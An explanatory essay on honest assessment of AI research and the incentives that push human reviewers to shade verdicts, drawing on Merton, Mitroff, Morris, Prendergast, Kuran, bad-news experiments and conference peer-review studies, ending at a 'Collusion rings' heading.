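# Honest assessment of other people's AI research, and the incentives that work against it

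## What does it mean to assess AI research honestly?

An honest assessor of research reports what they believe about someone's work after examining it, and states the limits of the examination and their own interests. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) assess each other's work all the time. Conference organisers use these assessments to choose papers, and companies and governments consult them when deciding whether a system is safe to use. By a long-standing norm in science, assessors should judge work by the quality of its question, method, evidence and argument, regardless of which friend, employer or group of researchers the verdict helps.

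Suppose a younger colleague asks a researcher who studies the safety of language models for her opinion of two papers. An old friend of hers wrote the first, which proposes a way to catch a model that deceives its users. He tested the method on only one model and never compared it with a simpler method. The second is by a critic who has called her whole field a distraction. It examines bias in hiring software, and the critic used a large sample and released the data. She thinks her friend's paper is weak and the critic's is strong.

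She has four duties to her colleague. She must believe what she reports. She must also have reached that belief on the merits, because sincere people can be partial. If she thinks one model is enough because she likes her friend, she reports her belief faithfully but still breaks the norm. She must state her uncertainty, since she has not run her friend's code and knows little about employment data. And she must disclose her interests, which here are a friendship and a quarrel. Disclosure helps her colleague discount a biased verdict, but it does not remove the bias.

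She would be lying if she called the friend's paper sound while thinking it was not. Shading is milder, and means making a judgement gentler or harsher than one's real view without stating a falsehood. For example, she might call the friend's results promising, mention the missing comparison last, and describe the critic's study as competent but narrow. Each of those statements might be accurate. Numerical scores make it harder to tell shading from lying. If she would privately give a paper 4 out of 10 and she writes 6, she has shaded by two points, but a 6 has no exact meaning, so nobody can show that she lied.

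A researcher withholds a judgement when she tells a colleague that she would rather not comment, perhaps for a good reason such as confidentiality. A single refusal need not mislead anyone, but if she regularly refuses only when a friend's work is bad, she misleads people who collect her opinions, because they hear only praise for her friends and a mixture of praise and criticism for everyone else.

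Audiences expect an advocate, such as an author presenting his own paper or a campaigner arguing for a law, to pick the best evidence for one side. They assume that an assessor has already looked at both sides, so the same sentence can be fair from an advocate and misleading from an assessor. Listeners can be misled when they cannot tell which role the speaker has taken, as when a researcher comments on a rival's paper while campaigning for a policy that the paper undermines.

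### The fields and the settings

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including harm from systems that act against their developers' intentions. AI ethics is research on the harms, unfairness and power relations of AI systems in use. Bias research belongs largely to AI ethics. It includes measuring whether a system makes more errors about women than about men, or rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. Researchers in both fields submit papers to the big machine-learning conferences, but each field also has its own meetings. Researchers who share concerns, venues and loyalties form a camp.

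AI researchers judge one another's work in four main settings. Two involve laboratories, the companies that train advanced AI models and employ researchers to study them. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that assesses a laboratory's models or safety claims.

| Setting | Who reads the judgement | Who can punish the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for a conference or journal | The authors, the other reviewers, and the chairs or editors who decide; at some venues, anyone | The chairs or editors, who know the reviewer's name even where the authors do not |
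| Public comment in a post, talk or interview | Anyone, including the authors and their friends | Usually no official body, but colleagues, employers and funders can withdraw goodwill, work or money |
| Discussion inside a laboratory | Colleagues and managers | The employer, through promotion, assignments or dismissal |
| Contracted work by an outside evaluator | The client first; the public only if a report comes out | The client, which can end the contract or cut off access to its models |

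Most of these penalties are social incentives, which reach the assessor through other people's approval, money or cooperation. Peer review also has formal penalties. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest meetings in the field, rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 506 reviewers had broken a rule they had expressly accepted on the use of language models (ICML, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). The rejected papers were the reviewers' own. The organisers penalised them for how they had produced their reviews, whether or not they believed what the reviews said.

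### Merton's norms and Mitroff's moon scientists

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the norm its classic statement in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), where he inferred four rules from what scientists praise and condemn in one another. One, which he called communism, makes findings common property, and the other three bear directly on assessment. Under universalism, scientists should accept or reject a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of the nationality, religion, class or personal qualities of whoever makes it, so the critic's rudeness about AI safety should not count against the hiring study. Under organised scepticism, they should suspend judgement and examine beliefs, including a friend's, by evidence and logic.

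Merton attributed disinterestedness in science, and the rarity of fraud, to policing by other experts. He did not think scientists unusually selfless, and he saw no satisfactory evidence that they had more integrity than other people. Because other experts can check a result, even a scientist who mainly wants to advance her career has good reason to be honest. Merton added that this control weakens where scientists deal mainly with lay people, who cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one.

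His mechanism fits experiments better than opinions about them, because a rival can repeat a measurement but has no similar way to check what a reviewer privately thought of a paper. A slant is even more likely to go unnoticed in assessments for the public or for a client, since those readers often lack the expertise to spot it.

Merton knew that the norm of universalism could fail under pressure. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto that set off a wartime dispute in which German, French and English scientists accused "enemy" colleagues of incompetence, dishonesty and trading favours. Merton read the episode as support for the norm, arguing that a charge of national bias only stings among people who think such bias is wrong. This is a fair point, but it makes the norm hard to disprove, because following it and breaking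 it both count as evidence for it.

Ian Mitroff, at the University of Pittsburgh, studied whether working scientists live up to the ideal. *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) describes the group he followed over three and a half years of the Apollo programme, 42 of the most prestigious researchers working on the lunar rocks. He interviewed them in four rounds, between missions, to learn whether those with a pet theory of the moon would give it up when new data came back. In a separate report, *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, he recounts that the scientists kept naming the same three colleagues as the least likely to change their minds. The scientists saw virtually no shift in those three people's positions over three years, yet they also counted them among the outstanding minds of the programme.

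Nearly everyone Mitroff interviewed laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer. One interviewee told him, "The statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in," and presented this shading as necessary to get a hearing.

From this material Mitroff built a set of counter-norms, rules that scientists also follow even though they conflict with the accepted norms of science. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* lists secrecy, particularism (weighing a claim by who makes it), self-interestedness and dogmatism. Mitroff argued that science needs both sets. His interviewees thought so too, reasoning that without bias some sides of an argument would go unheard, and without commitment nobody would find the energy for difficult work. He granted that many of these reasons might be rationalisations.

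Their defence of commitment gives a scientist reason to fight for her own theory, but much less reason to misreport what she thinks of someone else's. Mitroff did find the two hard to separate in practice, because his subjects could not discuss a theory without reacting, often fiercely, to the people behind it. One of them warned that lunar physics was untypical because it had more theorists than experimentalists, and until shortly before the interviews nobody could do experimental work on the moon.

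### The 2007 survey

A generation later, a much larger study, *Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007), analysed answers from 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. According to BITSS's *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*, the researchers asked respondents how far they agreed with Merton's norms, how far they followed them, and how far they thought other scientists did.

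*The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* reports that more than 90% of surveyed scientists subscribed to the norms, though around 30% said they did not always live up to them. Over 60% thought their peers mostly did the opposite, preferring secrecy to sharing and self-promotion to knowledge. Anderson, Martinson and De Vries found more behaviour that went against the norms in fields that scientists described as competitive.

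Those percentages are hard to reconcile. The respondents were roughly one another's colleagues, so if most scientists usually break the norms, more than 30% should have admitted to an occasional lapse. Part of the gap may come from the sample, which left out the senior scientists whom the respondents were presumably also judging. Another part is probably vanity. *Bounded research ethicality*, a study built on the Swedish Research Council's rules of good practice, found that researchers rated themselves as better than others in their field at following those rules. The 2007 figures are therefore good evidence of what scientists endorse and of how little they trust each other, but weaker evidence of how they behave.

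They also combine many kinds of conduct, and judging other people's work is only one of them. Questionnaires in this tradition do touch on it. PSU Psychology's *survey 02*, a classroom example, includes the statement that "Scientists generally evaluate research only on its merit". But a summary from the Online Ethics Center describes a widespread view among scientists that peer review is rigged in favour of certain senior people.

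Researchers do not value all of Merton's norms equally. A more recent survey, *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, found small majorities committed to universalism and organised scepticism, but a sizeable majority thought that personal beliefs and values should at least sometimes influence intellectual work. The survey behind *Why researchers cut corners* tested five questions on each norm, and these measured a distinct attitude for each of the other three norms but not for disinterestedness. An earlier study by Macfarlane and Cheng, cited by Gilmore (2024) in *Adherence to norms and counter-norms*, also placed disinterestedness last of the three norms it covered. Scientists seem more willing to commit to judging work fairly than to claim they have no stake in it. This is compatible with a norm of honest assessment,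 under which assessors may have interests but must declare them.

### What the codes ask of assessors

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has the broadest written code in the field. ACM addresses it to all computing professionals, including students and "influencers", and treats the public good as the primary consideration. Principle 2.4, in the list that SFU reproduces for its students, is to accept and provide appropriate professional review. Principle 2.5 is to evaluate computer systems and their impacts thoroughly and to analyze possible risks.

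*The ACM Code of Ethics* covers honesty under principle 1.3, which says professionals must not make deliberately false or misleading claims and should be forthright about conflicts of interest and the limits of their competence. The word "misleading" is important because it covers a good deal of shading the truth as well as lying. The Swedish Research Council addresses judging work on its merits more directly, and one of its eight rules is that researchers should be fair in their judgement of others' research.

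Conference rules are narrower and carry stronger penalties. For 2026, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) lets a reviewer declare a personal conflict that its standard definition misses and hide the entry from everyone except the programme chairs. The researcher in the example could use this to avoid reviewing her friend's paper without making the friendship public. Anyone who declares a false conflict to influence reviewer assignments risks having their own work rejected without review. ICML has nearly the same provision.

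Collusion gets the most attention. ICML forbids both explicit and tacit collusion, such as an arrangement between authors and reviewers to obtain favourable reviews. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, instructs reviewers to confirm that they have no known conflicts with the authors and to notify the programme chairs if anyone presses them to bias a review. At ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, reviewers who turn in extremely terse, unprofessional or machine-written reviews may lose the right to submit work in the next cycle.

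The organisers can check most of these things, at least in principle, but not whether reviewers believe what they write. NeurIPS came nearest to asking for this in 2025, when it instructed reviewers to revise a review if their evaluation had changed and to explain the change, and reminded them that consensus was valuable but not mandatory. A reviewer who scores an ally's paper two points too high, without any arrangement or prompting, has not colluded with anyone, and the chairs have little evidence to act on.

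Confidentiality is another common duty. ICML reviewers may not discuss a submission with anyone unless the programme chairs have approved it, and FAccT (2026), a leading conference for AI ethics, warns its reviewers against uploading submissions to outside websites. These rules protect authors' unpublished ideas, but they also mean that a reviewer who finds a serious flaw can raise it only within the review process.

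Conference rules mostly do not cover assessments made outside the review process. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* applies to authors and the programme committee. Someone who reviews a paper fairly and later misrepresents the published version online has broken no reviewing rule, and neither has a laboratory manager who disparages a rival's result in a meeting.

ACM's principles do extend to such people, and to evaluators under contract, but only in general terms. They do not settle whether a client may edit a report before publication, or what an evaluator should do when the client wants a finding removed. Under principle 1.7, professionals should honour confidentiality, which the SFU notes interpret as paying attention to non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator who has signed one and then discovers a danger has a duty to give a thorough account of the risk under principle 2.5 and to be discreet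 under principle 1.7. Because the public good comes first, she has a reason to speak, but she still has to work out how much she can say, and to whom, without breaking the contract.

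## Why would a fair-minded evaluator shade a judgement?

Confidentiality agreements keep some evaluators quiet. But an evaluator who is free to speak and doesn't want to mislead anyone can still have reasons to report something other than what she thinks. Economists have shown that she can have such reasons even when she wants exactly what her reader wants.

### The fear of looking partisan

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an informed adviser and a decision maker who cannot tell whether she shares his aims or always pushes the same conclusion. Its opening case is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A racist would give the same advice, so if the social scientist gives it, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her later advice on other policies. She may therefore recommend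 affirmative action against her own judgement, to keep her influence. An anonymous referee pointed out to Morris that journal editors face the same problem, since they cannot tell whether a referee favours a paper for its quality or out of ideological bias.

In a simplified version of the earlier example, with numbers, a conference chair asks the safety researcher to judge a new paper by the critic of her field. The paper is equally likely to be sound or weak, and her private reading is right 80% of the time. The chair thinks that 70% of evaluators from her field are fair and 30% are partisans who call all of this critic's work weak.

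If fair evaluators report truthfully, they say "weak" half the time, while partisans always say it. The chair hears "weak" in 65% of cases, and fair evaluators account for 35 of those 65 percentage points. When the researcher says "weak", his confidence that she is fair falls from 70% to about 54% (0.35/0.65). If she says "sound", he knows she is fair, because partisans never say it. He also learns less about the paper from her criticism than he should. His belief that the paper is weak rises from 50% to only about 66%, whereas the same verdict from someone he knew to be fair would raise it to 80%.

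Being right does not help her much. If later work confirms that the paper is weak, the chair's confidence in her fairness recovers to about 65%, still below the original 70%, because a partisan would have been right too. If the paper turns out to be sound, his confidence drops to about 32%. Morris proved that in his model, whenever the adviser's messages carry any information, the message that partisans favour lowers her standing, whichever way the facts turn out.

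Whether she gives in depends on how much she cares about later decisions. Morris measured the harm of a bad decision by the squared gap between the reader's belief and the truth. Suppose the researcher thinks the paper is weak and has one more to judge afterwards. Telling the truth now reduces the chair's expected error by about 0.34, but he will trust her less next time, which increases his expected error then by about 0.016. Shading would be worthwhile only if the next judgement mattered about 22 times as much as this one. An evaluator with only her influence to protect would therefore usually be honest.

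However, that threshold assumes that all the other fair evaluators are honest. It falls quickly once some of them start to shade:

| Fair evaluators who think the paper weak but say "sound" | Chance that someone who says "weak" is fair | Chance that the paper is weak, after "weak" | Chance that the paper is weak, after "sound" | How much more the next judgement must matter before shading pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
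| None | 54% | 66% | 20% | 22 times |
| Half | 37% | 61% | 40% | 5 times |
| All | 0% | 50% | 50% | Any amount |

When all fair evaluators say "sound", the chair learns nothing about the paper from either verdict, so an honest evaluator would lose her reputation without informing anyone. If the next judgement mattered ten times as much as the present one, the same people could settle into either honesty or shading, because nobody would gain by being the first to depart from what everyone else was doing.

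In Morris's full model, the partisans also think about the future, so they sometimes give unbiased advice to look fair. He found that if the fair adviser cares enough about later decisions, her efforts to distinguish herself from partisans are self-defeating, and no information gets through.

The decision maker in this model understands everyone's motives, so shading leaves him uninformed but does not bias his decisions on average. Real readers often take a verdict at face value, so shading would also mislead them.

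The decision maker's suspicion also has benefits. It makes partisans more careful, which Morris called the discipline effect, and it can help the decision maker learn whom to trust. Morris concluded that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of candour, depending on the model's parameters.

### The fear of looking disloyal

Suppose the researcher now discusses the same paper with colleagues in her own camp. They think that 70% of their members judge fairly and that the other 30% have sided with the critics and always praise the critics' papers. This time she risks her reputation by calling the paper sound, and the calculation is the same as before with the labels swapped. If she praises the paper, her colleagues' confidence that she is fair falls from 70% to 54%, and their belief that the paper is sound rises to only 66%. If she cares enough about her standing with them, she will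 call a strong paper weak.

Under Morris's model, therefore, an evaluator's verdict on the same paper changes with the audience rather than being generally lenient or harsh. She will be kinder to a rival in front of outsiders than among friends. Researchers could test this by comparing what the same people write under their names for different readers, or what they write with and without their names. Matching verdicts would count against the model.

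The prediction depends on the audience suspecting bias in one known direction. Morris also considered an adviser whom the audience thinks equally likely to favour either side. He found that she can report truthfully if she has only two verdicts to choose from, but he expected reports on a finer scale to cluster in the middle. So a reviewer who fears looking biased towards either camp, and who has to score a paper out of ten, might give it a 5 or a 6 whatever she thinks of it.

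Morris also assumed that the adviser cannot prove what she observed and that she values honesty only for its effect on decisions. Many researchers presumably dislike misreporting in itself. Morris acknowledged that an adviser who values honesty for its own sake would find it easier to distinguish herself from biased advisers, so his model is likely to overstate the loss of candour among such researchers.

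### Agreeing with the boss

A simpler reason an employee may shade her judgement is that her pay or promotion depends on a superior with his own opinions. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this problem can arise even when the boss isn't vain. If a firm can only evaluate work subjectively, the rewards it uses to encourage effort also encourage employees to conform to their supervisor's opinion.

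*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and hires an employee who can get a better one by working at it. If nobody will ever learn the true value, he can reward her only for coming close to his own estimate. This is reasonable as long as she doesn't know his estimate, because her best way to guess it is to study the problem carefully. Once she can also find out what he thinks, she has a reason to put her effort into that instead.

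Suppose a manager at a laboratory privately rates a rival's safety method 3 out of 10, and an analyst's tests lead her to rate it 7. If she doesn't know his view, she reports 7. If she has heard him complain about the method, and gives his complaints as much weight as her tests when she guesses his score, she reports 5. He sees a score close to his own and becomes more confident, although half of it is based on his own opinion.

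If Prendergast is right, staff reports should drift towards a superior's view only when staff know what it is. A laboratory could check this by collecting written assessments of some projects before the manager gives an opinion and of others afterwards. Nyman and Cummins found in *Yes-Men in Tournaments* that employees competing for promotion become yes men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives later. By that reasoning, this distortion is less likely to affect a claim that an experiment will test next month than an opinion about which research programme will matter in ten years.

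Overcoming Bias raises a good objection to Prendergast's model. In the model, a boss should hide his opinion until the last moment, yet bosses with yes men usually make their views plain. The post suggests that these bosses have their own bosses, who would take disagreement from a manager's staff as a sign that he is incompetent. A manager in that position wants agreement more than a good estimate, and his staff would have to be very brave or very secure to give him one.

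It is also unclear to what extent pay schemes must cause the problem. Prendergast argued that firms may do best to avoid incentive contracts so that workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that with well-designed contracts a worker will both make the effort and report truthfully. Rewarding evaluators for agreeing with one another creates a similar difficulty, which designers of scoring rules for truthful reviews have to deal with.

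An evaluator who disagrees openly may not be candid either. Kim and Ryu (2003), in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argued that someone may defy an instruction so that others, who cannot observe her ability, will think her information is accurate. A junior researcher might attack a famous paper for the same reason.

### Keeping quiet in a crowd

Morris and Prendergast each modelled an evaluator facing a single judge, while the economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when a whole community hides its opinions. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure, and "knowledge falsification" for misrepresenting what one believes to be true for the same reason. A dishonest review is closer to knowledge falsification.

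In Kuran's account, people weigh the discomfort of hiding their view against the penalty for expressing it, and the penalty shrinks as more people speak up. Suppose ten researchers all privately think that a popular test of model honesty is invalid. One would say so even if nobody else had. Another would say so once one person had spoken, a third once two had, and so on up to the tenth, who would need nine. All ten end up criticising the test. Now suppose the first becomes slightly more cautious and waits for one other person to speak. Nobody speaks, and to an outsider the silence would look like consent, although all ten still think the test is invalid.

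If this is right, observers should find that people are more critical in anonymous polls than under their own names, and that an apparent consensus sometimes collapses soon after a small event, such as one respected person's criticism. Both effects depend on people not knowing what their colleagues privately think. If the ten researchers had seen the results of an anonymous poll, each would have had much less to fear.

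Kuran's theory is easier to apply after an event than before it, because nobody can observe how many others must dissent openly before each person will join them. He accepted this, and argued that the same ignorance helps explain why the eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In research communities, silence about a paper is therefore poor evidence of agreement, but it isn't evidence of hidden dissent either, since people also say nothing when they think a paper is fine.

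### Reluctance to pass on bad news

The reasons so far assume that the evaluator is calculating, at least a little. But psychologists have found that people can be reluctant to deliver bad news even when they have nothing obvious to gain by holding it back.

In 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran one of the first experiments on people's reluctance to pass on bad news. While each of the 36 participants worked on a task, an experimenter came in and said that another participant, who was absent, should call home for some good news or, in other sessions, some bad news. After the experimenters left, an actor playing the absent man arrived. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told him he had a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him it was good, but when it was bad, only 26% told him so,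 even though he asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

Rosen and Tesser named the tendency to keep "mum" about undesirable messages the MUM effect. Most participants passed on the harmless part of the message and left out the worst part. A reviewer does something similar when she lists a paper's minor faults and omits the one that ruins it.

In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and Conlee tested whether people's willingness to pass on news from a phone call depended on who was listening. When the person the news concerned came back into the room, all the participants passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When a bystander came back instead, 85% told him about the call and whether the news was good or bad. If researchers behave the same way, other people may hear what is wrong with a weak paper before the person who wrote it does.

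*On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) later reproduced the effect with 165 people who had to tell a close friend or a stranger how that person had scored on a fake test. They waited longer before giving a low score than a high one, and the delay did not differ reliably between friends and strangers. In another experiment with 114 people, the delay grew as the score got worse. Dibble also coded recordings of the friends' and strangers' conversations, and found that people questioned the test's validity only when they reported a low score, which gave the listener a reason to ignore it.

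Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. People may dread the listener's distress, or they may worry about how they will look. According to The Decision Lab, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give someone test results, and told some of them that the test-taker could see them through a two-way mirror. Those participants were much slower to give bad results than good ones. Participants who thought the test-taker could not see them showed no such difference, which suggests that people hesitate in order to show the listener they are reluctant.

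*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports a field experiment that is harder to explain that way. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, people who found a postcard with an important message were more likely to return it if the message was favourable. The finders did not know the recipient and had little reason to worry about the impression they made, so at least some of the reluctance seems to be private.

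People who deliver bad news have reason to fear being disliked for it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a scenario in which people imagined learning from a nurse whether a skin biopsy was cancerous. When the news was bad, they liked that nurse less, but not a second nurse who was only arranging a follow-up appointment. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected, which is worrying for anyone who has to tell a confident author that his method does not work.

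These experiments differ from research assessment in two ways, which probably have opposite effects. The participants were passing on someone else's news, whereas an evaluator has reached the verdict herself and cannot disown it, which should make her more reluctant. But nobody had given Rosen and Tesser's participants the job of delivering the message. Head and colleagues did assign that job, to 35 students playing middle managers who had to pass on budget decisions. The researchers expected the students to use memos for refusals, but the students chose to deliver bad news face to face more often than by memo or telephone. An assigned reviewer may therefore find criticism easier than a colleague who is free to say nothing. If so, volunteered comments should be more favourable than commissioned ones on the same work.

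### Does a reputation for accuracy reward candour?

A long record of accurate verdicts may be worth more to an evaluator's career than any single act of tact. This is largely true in the worked example, because partisans there never say "sound", so a fair evaluator shows she isn't one the first time she calls one of the critic's papers sound. If she reports truthfully on three papers, there is a seven in eight chance that she will praise at least one. A chair who has seen all three reports will usually know that he can trust her criticism.

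Morris noted that if a new decision maker arrives each time and cannot observe what happened before, the adviser's reputation never changes. She then has no reason to fear looking partisan, but she also gains nothing by being accurate. A reader who comes across one critical post by a stranger is in much the same position as that decision maker.

Patience does not guarantee honesty either, as Morris found when he extended his model to an endless series of decisions. An adviser who always told the truth would eventually earn a high reputation, but an adviser who cares greatly about the future also loses relatively little by lying at the start to earn that reputation sooner. Morris gave an example in which honest communication can fail however patient the fair adviser is.

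The reply is strongest where the facts eventually show who was right. Morris showed that an adviser with perfect information could safely tell the truth, because the decision maker would treat any wrong message as proof of bias. If her information is right 80% of the time, honest mistakes look like bias. In Prendergast's model nobody ever learns the truth, so a subordinate can earn a reputation for accuracy only by agreeing with the boss.

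Only some judgements about AI research can be tested. If a safety researcher says that her friend's method will miss deception in other language models, someone can run it on those models and find out. But no experiment will show that she was wrong to call a critic's question unimportant, and her readers will judge her mostly by whether they agree.

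## Do conference reviewers report what they think?

For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, according to ICLR's retrospective. Nobody can check reviews against what the reviewers privately thought, so researchers have varied what reviewers know or stand to gain and looked at whether their scores change.

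### From submission to decision

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) divides the review process at a large conference into six stages, and a dishonest reviewer can exploit each one.

| Stage | What happens | What a dishonest reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Authors send in a paper, usually without their names on it | Tell an ally which paper is theirs |
| Bidding | Reviewers browse titles and abstracts and mark the papers they want | Bid for a friend's or a rival's paper |
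| Assignment | Software matches papers to reviewers, using the bids and each reviewer's publications | Edit their publication list to look like a better match |
| Reviewing | Several reviewers comment on the paper and score it | Score it above or below their real view |
| Discussion | Authors reply, and reviewers read each other's reviews and may change their scores | Argue for an ally, or give in to pressure |
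| Decision | An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs settle the list | Lobby the area chair in private |

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the review form that NeurIPS used in 2021. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10 and stated their confidence from 1 to 5. A reviewer could therefore soften her verdict without changing the paper's score, by reporting less confidence in a criticism than she had.

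Many reviewers have papers of their own under review at the same conference. ICML 2026 required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper they submitted, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. Reviewers therefore have a motive to score competing papers low, but at a large conference the motive is weak. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions in 2021. A reviewer who got one good paper rejected would have freed one place for the 6,788 rejected papers, so her own would hardly ever have benefited. She would gain more by delaying someone who was working on the same idea, or by helping a friend who could return the favour. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) points out that bidding also lets reviewers seek out papers whose methods they favour or oppose.

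### How much do honest reviewers disagree?

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS had two independent committees review about a tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common. With a different committee, about half the papers at the conference would have been different.

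NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become less consistent.

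Most of this disagreement has innocent explanations. The organisers showed the chairs of the split papers what the other committee had written, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a closely related earlier paper that the other had missed. Even co-authors, who have no obvious reason to mislead anyone about their joint papers, disagreed about a third of the time on which was better.

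Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts: the quality that all of a paper's reviewers saw in it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and her particular opinion of that paper. After they removed general harshness, about half of the remaining variation came from particular opinions. A reviewer's opinion can differ from the others' because she has different expertise or taste, or because she is lying, and the scores look the same either way.

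Suppose a reviewer privately agrees with the other reviewers about a friend's paper but adds two points to her score. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, even if every reviewer's individual opinion were honest, about 4% of reviews would score a paper at least two points above the reviewers' shared opinion of it. Among their roughly 6,000 scores, that is about 230 honest reviews at least as generous as hers, so the chairs would have little chance of identifying her by her score.

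Agreement between committees would not prove that reviewers were honest either, because two committees would also agree more often if all reviewers favoured famous authors. Later citations also don't show which reviewers were right about the accepted papers. Seven years after the 2014 conference, those papers' scores had no significant correlation with their citation counts. Scores did correlate with later citations among the rejected papers, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than good ones.

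### Famous authors

Researchers can look for a specific bias by hiding information from some reviewers but not others. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two groups. One group could see authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review), and the other could not (double-blind review). Nearly all of the 500 papers had two reviewers from each group.

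Reviewers who saw authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors (those with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference). The odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for these papers, 1.58 times for papers from top universities and 2.10 times for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook. A reviewer with a 25% chance of recommending a paper without seeing the names would have about a 41% chance after learning that it came from one of those companies.

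Reviewers who saw authors' names also bid for fewer papers, 19.9 on average against 24.9 for the others, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. The effect of having a female author was negative but not statistically significant, though it became significant when Tomkins and colleagues pooled their result with earlier experiments.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, found a serious problem with Tomkins and colleagues' analysis. Famous authors might write better papers, so Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' scores to control for quality. But the blind reviewers often disagreed, which made their scores an unreliable measure. If papers from top companies really are better and the blind scores capture only part of the difference, the rest will show up in the analysis as bias. In Stelmakh and colleagues' simulations, a test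 meant to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time could do so half the time or more. They did not claim that there was no bias at WSDM.

An experiment in orthopaedics avoids this problem because every reviewer judged the same paper. According to Tomkins and colleagues, Okike and colleagues wrote a fake study, listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, and had a journal send it to 256 reviewers. Of the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable than those who did not. So some prestige bias probably exists, though its size in machine learning is uncertain.

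A reviewer who sees a famous name may sincerely think better of the paper, so prestige bias does not show that reviewers write things they don't believe. To tell sincere bias from misreporting, researchers could check whether blind reviewers raise famous authors' scores after learning the names. Reviewers who do so without any new argument about the paper are probably deferring to the name. WSDM revealed the names before its discussion stage. The blind reviewers then changed 41 scores, and reviewers who had seen the names from the start changed 32. The difference was not significant, but Tomkins and colleagues did not report whether famous authors' scores went up.

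WSDM switched to double-blind review in 2018. This makes favouritism harder, but some reviewers can still guess who wrote a paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite software by Hill and Provost that correctly attributed anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications.

### Citations and competition

Some authors cite likely reviewers in the hope of pleasing them. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022), Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether this works, using 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers at ICML and a conference on algorithmic economics. After adjusting for the quality of the paper and the reviewer's expertise, they estimated that citing a reviewer's work raised the score she gave by about 0.23 points on a five-point scale. A full extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so a citation might move it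 up 2% or 3%. The citations weren't randomly assigned, so some of the effect may come from differences the adjustments missed. Reviewers may also find a paper more interesting when it builds on their own work, without meaning to reward the author.

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) studied rivalry directly in *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game*. Participants in a laboratory created images and reviewed each other's work to decide which would be exhibited. When they competed for rewards, they gave more unfair reviews and agreed less with one another. The researchers also collected 23,627 ratings from people outside the game. Reviewers in the competitive sessions had rejected more images, but by these ratings the ones they accepted were no better on average, because they had also rejected more good work.

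Competition also made the images more innovative and varied, so removing it would sacrifice some of that benefit. The experiment shows that people will misuse reviews when their own rewards are at stake, but the participants were judging pictures, with no career or long-term reputation to protect. Getting a competitor's paper rejected at a conference with thousands of papers also helps the reviewer much less than marking down a rival did in a small game.

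### Collusion rings

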